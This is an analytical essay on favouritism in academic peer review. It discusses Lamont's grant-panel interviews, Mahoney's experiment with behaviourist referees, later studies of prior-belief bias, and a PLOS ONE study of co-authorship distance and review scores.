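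Some panelists openly favoured proposals for reasons other than topic or school of thought. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's review of *How Professors Think*, a sociologist admitted giving a good proposal extra credit because it came from an institution that was strong in the field, and not from "some tiny little hole-in-the-wall college". This is institutional particularism, even if the sociologist was right that strong departments tend to produce better work.

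*Favouritism and Peer Review* questions whether liking work similar to one's own should count as favouritism. Academics choose their topics and methods partly because they judge them to be the best available. Someone who uses a method because it is reliable will naturally prefer proposals that use it to proposals that use an unreliable one. The post is equally charitable about the personal stories. It suggests that the panelist who opposed the Viagra proposal may have believed that medical research concentrates too much on men, and that her own life may only have made her more alert to this. n+1 reports a less charitable version, in which a panelist rejected a Viagra proposal because she was "so sick" of hearing about male sexuality.

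The post suggests that a fair-minded reviewer can name other topics and methods that are about as good as her own, and should be just as receptive to proposals that use them. This is a good test for self-interest and personal whims. The anthropologist might well fail it, since she presumably did not think songbirds were more worthy of study than every other bird. But the test would miss most cognitive particularism, because a reviewer who sincerely believes a rival school's methods are worse than her own can pass without treating them as equals. The post also warns reviewers against dismissing an approach on too little evidence, but a committed member of a school will usually think she has enough evidence.

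### From panelists' reasons to awards

Teplitskiy and colleagues write that several studies, including Lamont's, "demonstrate" that evaluators interpret soft criteria in ways that favour work similar to their own. Lamont's interviews do show that some evaluators say they do this, and that panelists would mention it to a colleague without much embarrassment, which would be surprising if everyone regarded it as a breach of Merton's norm. But the interviews don't show how often it happens or whether it changes who gets a fellowship.

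Lamont does not report how often her panelists favoured work like their own. Her four or five stories from 52 evaluators could mean that homophily is rare, or they could be the most colourful of many. The sociologist Craig Calhoun, in a comment on the publisher's page for the book, says that reviewers favour work like their own "much more than they realize". Lamont is more careful in the Harvard Gazette's *An attempt to define 'academic excellence'*, where she says that academics sometimes prefer similar research, consciously or not. In an excerpt from the book in HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia*, she likewise writes that panelists' routine ways of thinking and their networks "may lead them to assume that what appeals to them is simply best". It is plausible that reviewers have a preference they don't notice, but interviewing them is a poor way to measure it.

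The effect on awards is harder still to judge. If five panelists each score proposals from 1 to 5 and the anthropologist gives the songbird proposal an extra point, its average rises by 0.2, which matters only if it was already close to the cut-off. Another panelist may be adding a point to a proposal about tennis. Such personal tastes will tend to be scattered across proposals, and their effects on the direction of research partly cancel out, whereas a bonus that all five give to their own school of thought does not. So the most memorable stories in Lamont's list are probably the least important for the question that Travis and Collins raised. An average is a simplification, because panelists discuss proposals and an enthusiast may persuade the others.

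The stated reason may not be the real one either. The anthropologist might have supported an excellent proposal on songbirds even if she had never visited Tucson, and mentioned the trip because it made a pleasant story. To find out, a researcher would need to know how she scored equally good proposals on other subjects, and how panelists with no interest in birds scored this one.

Lamont had access to the panelists' preliminary evaluations and the lists of awards. In principle, someone could have classified every proposal by its resemblance to each panelist's own research and checked whether closer resemblance went with higher scores. That was not her purpose. She says in *Inside the Sausage Factory* that she is agnostic about whether peer review as a whole is fair, and that she treats panelists' accounts as "social facts worth accounting for". She also denies taking them at their word.

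The composition of the panels limits what they could reveal about schools of thought. When five or six members come from different disciplines, two rival historians or two rival economists will seldom serve together. Panelists also wanted to spread the awards around. According to n+1, 34% of those interviewed mentioned diversity of discipline as a consideration, while 14% mentioned race. Spreading awards across disciplines gives philosophers some protection from historians, but it doesn't help a philosopher whose school is out of favour with other philosophers. At the ACLS, that philosopher's biggest risk may have come earlier, when two readers from the general field helped to eliminate half of the proposals before the rest reached the panels that Lamont's interviews covered.

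The panelists were not typical reviewers, either. Lamont writes in the HuffPost excerpt that programme officers tend to invite established and collegial people. The officers told Guetzkow and colleagues that they had picked several panelists for their openness to interdisciplinary work. Such people may well favour their own kind of research less than most academics do. The panelists also had to defend their opinions to colleagues from other fields, unlike a journal referee working alone.

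## The rules Lamont's panels used to judge other disciplines

Almost every panelist in Lamont's study thought that the panel had been fair and had picked the best proposals, although economists, historians and English scholars had to agree on a single list of winners. Mallard and colleagues found that by "fair" the panelists meant that they had followed the rule of cognitive contextualization, judging each proposal by the standards of its own field rather than applying the same criteria to every proposal.

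### Cognitive contextualization

Lamont's panelists described cognitive contextualization. One anthropologist gave a high rating to a political scientist's proposal because it included "an enormous amount" of fieldwork for a political scientist. She said she would have rated it lower if an anthropologist had written it, because the fieldwork would not have been enough. Michel Callon, and later Harry Collins and Robert Evans, had suggested the opposite, that reviewers reach fair decisions by turning their personal standards into general ones that fit a wide range of work.

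So she could give two different scores to the same text, depending on the applicant's department. This seems to conflict with Merton's universalism, under which facts about the applicant shouldn't matter. She could reply that she uses the department to work out what the project is supposed to contribute, and that long fieldwork is a bigger contribution in a discipline where few people do it.

If panelists follow the rule, it should restrain cognitive particularism between disciplines. An economist who thinks that only mathematical models count as rigorous has to put that belief aside when reading a history proposal. This is harder when the two disciplines' standards are further apart.

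### The four styles

Mallard and colleagues sorted panelists' remarks about theory and method into four "epistemological styles", meaning preferences about how to build and prove theories. The styles differ on whether personal, political or social reasons can help justify a project, and on whether the method should preserve the detail of a case or reduce it to variables.

| | Preserve the detail of the case | Test hypotheses that generalise |
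|---|---|---|
| Personal, political or social reasons count | Constructivist | Utilitarian |
| Only intellectual reasons count | Comprehensive | Positivist |

An English scholar with a constructivist style liked an applicant's personal responses to sculptures because they revealed something about the art. Panelists with a comprehensive style want close attention to a complicated subject, with theory in the background. One historian disliked a proposal whose author "really had nothing except the theory". Positivists want a claim that evidence could disprove. Utilitarians want that too, but also want the research to be useful. One utilitarian compared the study of racism to research on viruses, in which thousands of experiments fail before somebody finds a cure.

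The comprehensive style was by far the most common. The table gives the number of panelists who used each style at least once in their interviews. Some used two, so the columns add up to more than the number of panelists.

| Style | Humanities (14 panelists) | History (14) | Social sciences (21) | All (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructivist | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 (22%) |
| Comprehensive | 12 | 11 | 15 | 38 (78%) |
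| Positivist | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 (29%) |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 (10%) |

A proposal in the comprehensive style would probably have found a sympathetic reader on most of these panels. A constructivist applicant's chances may have depended more on the competition. In one competition, three of the four panelists interviewed used the constructivist style. In another, five of the eight used the positivist style and none used the constructivist style. Constructivist applicants to that competition needed panelists to apply standards that none had used in their interviews.

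The comprehensive category may also be too broad. Mallard and colleagues tried to divide it, for instance by separating scholars who interpret a case in order to explain it from those who only interpret it, but got no conclusive results.

Their argument is harder to reconcile with the finding that 31 of the 49 panelists used only one style. If panelists adapt their standards to each proposal, more of them should have used several. Mallard and colleagues explain that panelists often kept quiet about proposals they felt unqualified to judge. The positivist political scientist, for example, said he tended to "shut up on the history ones". But a panelist who applied one style to everything would also be counted as using only one. The count is inconclusive because the interviews didn't cover every proposal and a panelist can adapt without changing style, as the anthropologist did when she changed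 only how much fieldwork she expected.

### The cod ports in two styles

The historian from the previous section proposes to compare how two cod ports survived the bad catches of the 1890s. Suppose she plans to read the harbour records of both ports and reconstruct who lent money to whom, which crews left and how families got through the winter. She makes no claim about fishing towns in general.

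A reader with a comprehensive style gives this proposal 5 out of 5 because the records are rich and the applicant doesn't force the two ports into a theory. A positivist gives it 2. He wants to know what larger class of events the ports belong to, which explanations she is comparing, and what evidence in the records would prove her wrong. Because the ports differ in so many ways, he can't tell from them which difference mattered.

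Suppose she rewrites the proposal to predict that ports with many small lenders survive bad catches better than ports that depend on one merchant, and plans to test this by coding the records of 30 ports. The positivist raises his score to 5. The comprehensive reader lowers hers to 2 because the proposal now treats the families and crews only as data.

Under cognitive contextualization, the positivist should go back to the first version and ask whether it is good history. If he does this honestly, he may give it a 4 even though he would never do such a study himself.

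But the rule works less well if the applicant is a political scientist. One political scientist in the interviews looked for "disconfirmable knowledge". Another said that when people ask for an applicant's "analytic puzzle", it "completely drives me crazy". Both could give the two-port study whatever score they already preferred and say they were applying the standards of political science. Cognitive contextualization can protect one discipline from another, but it protects a school of thought much less from its rivals in the same discipline. Mallard and colleagues studied no single-discipline panels, but they suggest that such panels might show less respect for the autonomy of subfields.

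### Deferring to the expert

According to Lamont and colleagues, panelists customarily defer to whoever knows the topic best and treat each discipline as sovereign over its own proposals. They also practise methodological pluralism, meaning they don't use the meeting to attack each other's methods.

Deference can limit cognitive particularism because the panelists most likely to misjudge a distant field rely on others' judgment. An anthropologist told the interviewer that she couldn't tell good philosophy proposals from bad ones, so she always deferred to panelists with some expertise. If she had voted on her own taste, her dislike of abstraction would have hurt philosophers' proposals, or her interest in a topic would have helped them.

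The danger is that the expert's own preferences then count for more. Suppose five panelists would each give the cod proposal 3 out of 5 on its merits. The only historian among them belongs to a school that favours comparisons between places, so she adds b points. If each of the other four moves a fraction d of the way towards her score, the panel's average rises by

$$\frac{b(1+4d)}{5}$$

If one panelist adds a one-point bonus and the others don't defer, the average score rises by 0.2. If the others move halfway towards the higher score, the average rises by 0.6, and if they defer completely, it rises by the full point. A historian from a rival school could have objected, but these panels seldom had one. One historian who was alone on a panel felt uneasy: "I'm the only one here and I hope I'm doing this right."

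Another historian had wanted to contest a specialist's opinions on some proposals about Russia. She gave way when the specialist said that one proposal was "fairly banal" and that there were already eleven books in Russian on its subject. The panel accepted both claims. Deferring about the books was sensible, since nobody else on the panel could be expected to know them. But historians from different schools could disagree about whether a twelfth would be banal, because that depends on what one wants from a history of Russia.

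Other panelists can't easily check the expert, either, because they treat doubting an expert's judgement as a breach of the rule. Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi later compared Lamont's panels with four that Huutoniemi had studied at the Academy of Finland. They found less deference on panels from a single discipline, where several people could claim to be the expert. Having several experts makes it harder for one school to prevail unnoticed, unless they all belong to that school.

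Many panelists said that experts are tough on their own field, which makes deference to them less worrying. One panel chair claimed that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals it would fund, because people are "really tough on their discipline". An English professor said he gave high marks to exciting proposals from fields he didn't know, and then somebody who did know the field pointed out that the work wasn't original. Lamont and colleagues suspect that panelists are harsh on their own fields partly to look fair.

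This is decent evidence against simple favouritism towards one's own discipline, though it comes from panelists' impressions rather than a comparison of scores. Panelists could still favour their own school of thought. A historian who rejects six proposals from rival schools and supports one from her own, for example, will seem tough on history. Toughness may also depend on how well a discipline usually does. One historian said he was sometimes harder on his own field, but added that history wins plenty of awards, so "it's a luxury I can afford". Other panelists described the two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy win something.

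### Self-interest, taste and consistency

Panelists are also supposed to set aside self-interest, idiosyncratic taste and disciplinary prejudice, according to a passage from the book quoted on Bookmate's *Michèle Lamont* page. They took the rule against self-interest seriously. One historian stayed out of the discussion of his favourite proposal because its author had done some independent work with him and quoted him at length. Recusal of this kind, like a conflict-of-interest rule, mostly guards against institutional particularism.

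Panelists were more relaxed about taste. An English professor said he used both his best neutral judgement and his own taste, and would give up only the second if other people's arguments seemed sound. Yielding on taste should stop a panelist from fighting for a proposal just because she finds it charming, but it won't stop her from opposing a study of a single place if she thinks such studies explain very little, because she considers that a neutral judgement. Lamont and colleagues also found that panelists relied more on taste when judging other disciplines, since they couldn't assess the technical side. Panelists didn't think this made the process unfair, because they had nothing to gain from another discipline's award.

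Reviewers can't easily set aside a disciplinary prejudice they don't know they have. One panelist suspected that he was giving anthropology and history lower scores than the other social sciences. He did the calculation, found a modest gap, and told the panel. This was admirable, and other panels could easily do the same. The gap doesn't prove prejudice, because the anthropology and history proposals might have been worse, but his colleagues could at least compare his scores with their own.

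A reviewer can be consistent and still favour work that resembles their own. One historian complained that another asked "What's the hypothesis?" of every proposal. Cognitive contextualization calls for consistency within a discipline, so a panelist who forgives thin archives in one history proposal should forgive them in the next, even if it comes from a school she dislikes. That would expose a reviewer who makes exceptions for friends, but not one who marks down every trawl survey for not being a model. In the Finnish comparison, panelists in the sciences cared more than those in the social sciences and humanities about consistent criteria and setting taste aside.

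### Three arguments about whose standards applied

The twelve panels had three serious disputes, each about which standards were appropriate. Mallard and colleagues treat these disputes as evidence that the rule exists, since people get angry when somebody breaks a rule they care about.

One dispute began when a political theorist supported a philosophy proposal that an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance languages thought too general. One opponent said she always deferred to experts, but the theorist had stepped "outside of his field and into mine". According to the theorist, another said she was ordinarily prejudiced against political theory. The programme officer had to call a vote, which was very unusual, and the theorist left thinking the panel had made the wrong decision.

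Another dispute concerned a geographer who wrote that she would "measure" a change. An economist objected that she gave no method for measuring anything. Colleagues accused him of imposing his discipline's standards on geography, and he answered that he was holding her to her own. A historian thought "measure" referred to a qualitative assessment. The panelists had seven minutes for the proposal and never agreed, but they funded it. The historian doubted they would have if he hadn't "thrown a fit".

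In the remaining case, a political scientist objected that a proposal was "ideological and not objective", though some members of the panel regarded political commitment as a strength. The chair asked two more panelists to read the proposal. Neither liked it, and the historian who had supported it gave in.

These stories support the claim that panelists hold the rule, since the economist would hardly have defended himself by appealing to it if he thought it unimportant. But they also show that the rule gives little guidance when a proposal could belong to more than one field, or when a discipline contains several styles. The geographer got her fellowship at least partly because a historian on the panel was willing to make a scene. With a milder historian, the panel could have followed the same rule and rejected her.

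There were three quarrels in twelve panels, which may mean that the rules usually work and panelists judge each other's fields fairly. But the low number could have other causes. Programme officers chose panelists for their interpersonal skills and put the easiest decisions first, and panelists who felt out of their depth said nothing. Panelists may also avoid quarrels by letting the local expert decide.

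### The critics and Lamont's reply

Critics of *How Professors Think* complained that Lamont stayed too close to the panelists' own view of themselves. Printculture's *Learn to Think Like a Professor in Two Hours or Less!* compares the book to a police story with "no crooked cops". The reviewer had seen people manipulate such decisions, sometimes because they "just hated a certain school of thought" and wanted to stop it from spreading. That would be deliberate cognitive particularism, which panelists would be unlikely to admit to a sociologist like Lamont.

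The complaint is somewhat unfair to the book, since n+1 reports that Lamont describes horse trading, strategic voting and bullying. One panel failed to award all its fellowships because it ran out of time. But the complaint is a good objection to using the interviews as evidence that panels are fair, because panelists who broke the rules would probably describe them in much the same words as panelists who followed them.

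In *Inside the Sausage Factory*, Lamont answered critics who charged that she took panelists at their word. She wrote that she had concluded only that the vast majority of evaluators think the system works and say they follow rules that keep it fair, not that it does work. But she also made the stronger claim that panelists' beliefs about the process "do make the system fairer".

Believing that the system is fair could plausibly make panelists judge more fairly. Many take the invitation to serve as a sign that colleagues consider them fair-minded, and they hope to improve that reputation. Someone who believes that the others are judging fairly also has less reason to trade votes. But the same belief could increase cognitive particularism, because a panelist who is sure that the panel is fair has little reason to check whether she gives historians lower scores. Lamont's reply gives no evidence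 of which effect is larger.

Lamont (2013), in *Revisiting How Professors Think across National and Occupational Contexts*, reports an objection to these rules from Valiente, who had served as an evaluator in Spain. Disinterested reviewers are hard to find in a small research community, and Valiente warned that respect for cognitive contextualization could make it harder to denounce evaluators who openly favour researchers close to them. Valiente was worried about personal ties, but the same deference would protect a reviewer who favours a school of thought.

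Lamont did not dispute this. She wrote that it would be unreasonable to expect the same rules in countries without the conditions that support them in the United States, such as a very large research community spread over many distant institutions. Bringing in foreign reviewers, as some European funders do, may make favours to acquaintances less likely, but *Peer review across borders* (2025) warns that the diversity of international panels may hinder the development of informal norms.

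### Whether the rules change who wins

The interviews show that panelists hold these rules. They described the rules independently, got angry when they thought a colleague had broken one, and used them to defend their own conduct. There is also some evidence that the rules change what individual panelists do. The anthropologist said she would have scored the same fieldwork differently, and the historian who doubted the Russia specialist kept her objections to herself.

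Nobody has used this material to show that the rules change who wins, or that they make panelists less inclined to favour their own school. Mallard and colleagues say in a note that they did not analyse how the styles relate to differences in ranking. According to n+1, philosophy and English win disproportionately few fellowships. This could mean that cognitive contextualization fails for the disciplines that most need it, but it may also reflect the number of applicants, as may the historians' large share of awards. Panelists could also have applied a discipline's standards correctly and found its proposals weak.

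The panelists' preliminary evaluations, which could have been used to look for homophily, could also help to test the rules. A researcher could measure the gap between a proposal's scores from panelists who share its style and from those who don't, before and after the discussion. If the average gap fell from 1.0 points to 0.4, discussion would have removed more than half of the disadvantage. But the gap would also shrink if everyone copied the expert. To tell whether panelists were following the rules or copying the expert, the researcher would need to check whether the gap still shrinks on panels where two experts from rival schools disagree.

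## Mahoney's experiment on referees who disagreed with the results

The proposals that Lamont's panelists scored differed in quality as well as style, so nobody could tell how much of a low score came from the panelist's own preferences. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney had already avoided this problem by writing the manuscript himself. He sent journal referees a report of an invented experiment, varying the results but keeping the procedure the same.

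### One procedure, five manuscripts

Mahoney chose a question on which behaviourists, who study how rewards and other consequences shape behaviour, had a firm opinion. Their critics argued that a child who wins prizes for doing puzzles will lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Behaviourists almost uniformly denied this and said rewards often increase a child's interest.

In the invented study, three groups of preschool children could play with wooden puzzles or books. For four weeks, one group won toys for solving more puzzles, another had the puzzles without prizes, and a third had neither puzzles nor books. After a six-week break, all the children got both activities back, without prizes.

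In the first version of the manuscript, the children who had won prizes did best after the break, as behaviourists would expect. For the second version, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves, so the children who had been given puzzles but no prizes did best instead. The third version left out the results. The last two versions had ambiguous results, which the discussion section interpreted as support for behaviourism in one and as evidence against it in the other.

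The referees were 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist psychology. Mahoney assigned 15 of them at random to each version, told them that the paper was for a book on behaviour modification, and withheld the author's name. An associate editor of the journal had approved the introduction and the procedure. Mahoney got 67 reviews back, 12 to 14 for each version. Only four of the 57 referees who later answered a questionnaire had been at all suspicious.

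### The scores

Referees rated each part of the paper as poor, marginal, adequate or good, which Mahoney converted to 0, 2, 4 and 6. He converted their recommendations in the same way, from 0 for rejection to 6 for acceptance without changes.

| Results in the manuscript | Relevance | Method | Contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For behaviourism | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Against behaviourism | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
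| None | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed, discussed as favourable | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed, discussed as unfavourable | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

All the referees thought the topic was relevant. But they rated the same procedure 4.2 when the results suited behaviourists and 2.4 when the results didn't, and their average recommendation was 3.2 for the favourable version and 1.8 for the unfavourable one. One referee called the favourable version "a very fine study", while a referee of the unfavourable version complained that "there are so many problems with this paper".

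Referees rated the manuscript without results about as highly for publication as the favourable one, which suggests that they punished the unwelcome result more than they rewarded the welcome one. They rated the manuscripts with mixed results lowest, and which side the discussion took made no detectable difference, so agreeing with these referees was not enough to win their support.

The main comparison includes only 26 people, and the gap in method scores is barely significant (t = 2.06). The confidence intervals Mahoney printed are wrong because they are centred on the t statistics instead of the differences in score. Recalculated from his averages, the interval for the method gap runs from just above zero to about 3.5 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the result affected the method score, but poor evidence of the size of the effect.

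### An accidental test of scrutiny

Because of a typing error, the manuscript gave the number of children as eight, although it described dividing them into threes and its table of results listed twelve. Three of the 12 referees who read the favourable version pointed out the contradiction, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unfavourable one.

A method score is a matter of opinion, but this mistake was in every referee's copy. Some who liked the paper may have noticed it and thought it too trivial to mention. Either way, the editor would have heard about it much less often when the referee welcomed the result. Suppose 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable papers each contain a fatal error, and referees report it at the rates in Mahoney's experiment. The error would go unreported in about 75 of the favourable papers and 29 of the unfavourable ones.

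People also check some of their own results more carefully than others. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, gave 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank a dataset on a teaching programme in which the number 99 stood for a missing test score. Applicants who forgot this would find a false effect, and the first one they found was randomly assigned to be either positive, as earlier studies had led them to expect, or negative. They were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it gave the unexpected result. This difference is much smaller than the one among Mahoney's referees, but the sample is far larger. The applicants also had no school of thought to defend and every reason to get the answer right, so surprise alone seems to be enough to make people look harder.

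### The agreement between referees

Mahoney also reported that his referees hardly agreed with each other. The intraclass correlation was 0.03 for method, −0.07 for relevance and 0.30 for both contribution and recommendation, whereas the referees had predicted about 0.7 on every item.

These figures are less alarming than they look. They can be reproduced from Mahoney's other statistics by treating the five versions as five different manuscripts. Since all five had the same procedure, the referees had no real difference in method to agree about, and the figure for method would have been close to zero even if they had disagreed only slightly. The NIH study of 25 successful proposals had a milder form of the same problem. The versions differed mainly in their results, so the 0.30 for recommendation partly measures the effect of the results on the referees, which is the bias Mahoney was looking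 for.

The spread of scores among referees who read the same version is better evidence of disagreement. For the method of the unfavourable version, the standard deviation was 2.4, and the largest possible standard deviation on that scale is about 3. Some of these behaviourists must have thought the procedure was good and others that it was poor.

### What the fixed method rules out

If a journal's records showed that behaviourist referees rejected most papers critical of rewards, those papers might have been worse, or the editor might have sent them to harsher referees. In Mahoney's experiment, both versions of the paper described the same procedure, and random assignment made harsh referees equally likely to get either one. The two versions also reported equally clear effects, so a general preference for papers that find something can't explain the gap.

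That last point distinguishes the experiment from a larger one by Emerson and colleagues on 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), these reviewers rated the same trial's methods higher, and found fewer errors in it, when it reported a benefit than when it reported no difference. The pattern is very like Mahoney's, but it may reflect a preference for positive findings that reviewers from every school share.

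Mahoney inferred his referees' beliefs about rewards from their work for a behaviourist journal rather than asking them. Some of them probably had doubts, but this would tend to shrink the gap between their ratings of the favourable and unfavourable versions, so it isn't a strong objection to the finding. A more serious problem is that the experiment had no comparison group of behaviourism's critics. If they had also given the unfavourable version low marks, the reason would have to be something odd about that result rather than the referees' school. The experiment also covers only one journal and one dispute, at a time when behaviourists felt under attack.

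Wang and Sandström take Mahoney's finding to imply that reviewers would support manuscripts similar to their own. This goes beyond what he tested, because all five versions were equally close to the referees' work in topic, method and references, and only the conclusion changed. The experiment is evidence that a school's beliefs can affect its members' verdicts, but here those beliefs led referees to judge a paper less favourably even though it was very close to their research. The result also can't be applied directly to grant proposals, which have no results yet, although a reviewer may guess what a project will find.

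### Later experiments

Later researchers seem to have varied Mahoney's design more often than they have repeated it, and some of the variations fill these gaps.

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) included the rival group. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent a report of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. The report was of high or low quality, with a positive or negative result. Both groups gave better ratings to results they agreed with, so the ratings can't be explained by one result being less believable than the other. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, and they may have been the people with the strongest opinions.

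Other experiments did not have to guess what people believed. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 participants predicted a study's outcome before reading about it, and rated its method more highly when their predictions were right. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* describes an experiment that created the beliefs by giving some people evidence that dinosaurs were warm-blooded and others evidence that they were cold-blooded, then asking them to judge further data. This is the neatest solution because beliefs are assigned at random, but a newly acquired belief is a weak substitute for membership of a school of thought.

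Scientists show the effect as well as laypeople. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) presents its results as further evidence of confirmation bias within scientific psychology. Whether expertise reduces the effect is less clear. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychologists more than undergraduates. But among the biologists who interpreted ambiguous graphs in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* (2023), the most experienced relied least on their prior beliefs.

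The early experiments may also have exaggerated the size of such biases. Discover reports on a preregistered field experiment with conference reviewers in which statistically significant results made less difference than in most earlier studies of this kind. Mahoney's experiment was small, and small experiments tend to get noticed when their effects happen to come out large.

### Honest reasons to doubt a surprising result

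None of these experiments shows that the evaluators were unreasonable. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) points out that if a friend reports a polar bear in Berkeley, it is sensible to doubt the friend's eyesight. A referee may likewise take a very surprising result as a sign that something went wrong in the study.

Suppose a behaviourist is 90% sure that rewards do no harm. From the procedure alone, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the study is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. If the study is sound, she expects an unwelcome result with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it is flawed, the probability is 0.5. When the unwelcome result arrives, Bayes' theorem gives

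$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{unwelcome}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.18}{0.8 \times 0.18 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.59$$

So her confidence in the study should fall from 80% to 59%. A result that supported her view would have raised it to 87%. A referee from the rival school, who is 90% sure that rewards do harm, should reach the opposite verdicts.

| Referee's belief that rewards do no harm | Study is sound, if it finds no harm | Study is sound, if it finds harm |
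|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 59% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 59% | 87% |

Referees who reason honestly can therefore produce the same kind of gap that Mahoney found. They can even be justified in checking some papers more closely than others, because looking for errors is more worthwhile when an error is more likely (41% against 13% here).

But by the same calculation, the behaviourist's confidence that rewards do no harm should fall from 90% to 66%. If she marks down the method and remains 90% sure, she is using her doubts about the method to protect her belief. Mahoney didn't measure whether his referees changed their minds. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured this in 1,096 psychologists and found that they changed their beliefs in response to new evidence, but by less than they should have.

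The defence also works only for flaws that the referee can't see, such as careless record-keeping, because a surprising result is no reason to misjudge something printed on the page. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, tested this with descriptions of invented economics studies that reported either a sizeable effect or almost none. PhD students and early-career researchers rated the studies with almost no effect as 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although the standard errors were the same. That looks more like a mistake in statistical reasoning than a Bayesian inference.

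In their main experiment, with 480 economists, Chopra and colleagues also varied whether experts had predicted a large effect. When a study found almost nothing after such a prediction, the economists rated its chance of publication a further 6.3 percentage points lower, but their ratings of its quality did not detectably change. If they had been reasoning like the behaviourist in the example, their opinion of its quality should have fallen too. The quality estimate is imprecise, though, so a modest fall is still possible.

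Even a perfectly rational referee can cause trouble for a journal by marking down a method because of its result. An editor who asks about the method may want to know how good the procedure is, and readers will later apply their own doubts to the result, so the same doubt may count twice. If every referee comes from one school, journals will also publish fewer of the studies that could have changed that school's views. The next generation of referees will then read those journals and become even more confident.

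Mahoney suggested asking referees to judge a study's relevance and method without seeing its results. This would remove the bias he found, but it wouldn't help a study whose method the referees already distrust.

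## Neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE

Mahoney controlled what his referees read, but he had to invent the paper and guess the referees' beliefs from the journal they worked for. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied real reviews, using the files on 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. They checked whether reviewers gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network.

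*PLOS ONE* is an online journal covering all of science and medicine. It asks reviewers to judge a manuscript's scientific validity, not its novelty or importance. It has no page limit, so it can publish everything that passes. It eventually accepted 73% of the manuscripts in the study. Taste and self-interest should therefore have mattered less than at most journals, so the journal was a good place to look for the effect of shared beliefs about validity.

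Neuroscientists also disagree about many things. Some think their colleagues focus too much on single neurons and miss how neurons interact. Others doubt that findings in mice apply to humans, and experimentalists often disagree with computational modellers.

### Distance in the co-authorship network

Teplitskiy and colleagues looked up everyone each author and reviewer had ever published with, and joined these ties into a network of about 1.8 million people. A reviewer who had published with an author was at distance 1, and one who only had a co-author in common with an author was at distance 2. They grouped everyone further away as "3+" because their data on longer chains were incomplete.

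Most manuscripts had several authors, so a reviewer's distance from a manuscript was the distance to the closest author. This makes sense in a field organised around labs, where a reviewer may know the head of the lab well but not the junior authors. But a reviewer who wrote one paper with one of eight authors long ago is then counted as being as close as a reviewer who has worked with an author for twenty years.

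Direct co-authors wrote more than 1,000 of the reviews. The published mean and standard deviation imply that, where the distance was known, direct co-authors wrote about 8% of the reviews, reviewers at distance 2 about 24%, and more distant reviewers the other 68%.

The co-authorship network doesn't show when each tie formed. When Teplitskiy and colleagues checked 100 ties, about 23 dated from after 2012, so some "co-authors" had not yet published together when one reviewed the other. Many of them were probably already collaborating. But some may have started to collaborate later because they liked each other's work, in which case the ties are partly a result of the reviewer's approval, not a cause of it.

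### Two reviewers of the same manuscript

Reviewers recommended rejection, major revision, minor revision or acceptance, which Teplitskiy and colleagues scored from 1 to 4. Across all manuscripts, first-round scores fell by 0.195 points with each step away from the authors. Editors may have sent better manuscripts to closer reviewers, though, so the next step was to compare reviewers of the same manuscript, using a regression of the form

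$$\text{score}_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta \cdot \text{distance}_{ij} + \gamma \cdot \text{controls}_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *i* is the reviewer and *j* the manuscript. The term α<sub>j</sub> absorbs whatever is the same for every reviewer of a manuscript, including its quality. The controls are the reviewer's citation record and number of co-authors.

The fall per step shrank to 0.088 points without the controls and 0.107 with them. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to have come from which manuscripts reached which reviewers, and a study without this comparison would have greatly overstated the favouritism. The remaining 0.107 points is unlikely to be chance (the standard error is 0.026). But the estimate uses far fewer than 7,981 manuscripts, because only those with reviewers at different distances can contribute. The published degrees of freedom imply that fewer than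 3,000 manuscripts had at least two reviewers whose distance was known.

A bonus of 0.11 points is equivalent to about one reviewer in nine raising the recommendation by one category, for example from major to minor revision. The gap between direct co-authors and reviewers at a co-authorship distance of three or more was 0.23 points, equivalent to nearly one reviewer in four doing so.

The effect looks larger for rejections. Teplitskiy and colleagues' model predicts that 7.1% of direct co-authors would recommend rejection, compared with 20.4% of the most distant reviewers. If a manuscript has two reviewers who decide independently, the chance that at least one recommends rejection is about 14% when both are direct co-authors and 37% when both are among the most distant.

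These are recommendations, which an editor can overrule, and Teplitskiy and colleagues don't estimate how many final decisions changed. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of almost the same reviews, does report acceptance rates. The journal asked authors to suggest reviewers at the time, and it accepted 89% of manuscripts when the authors had suggested every reviewer and 67% when the editor had chosen them all. The choice of reviewers probably accounts for some of this difference, but the manuscripts may also have differed in quality.

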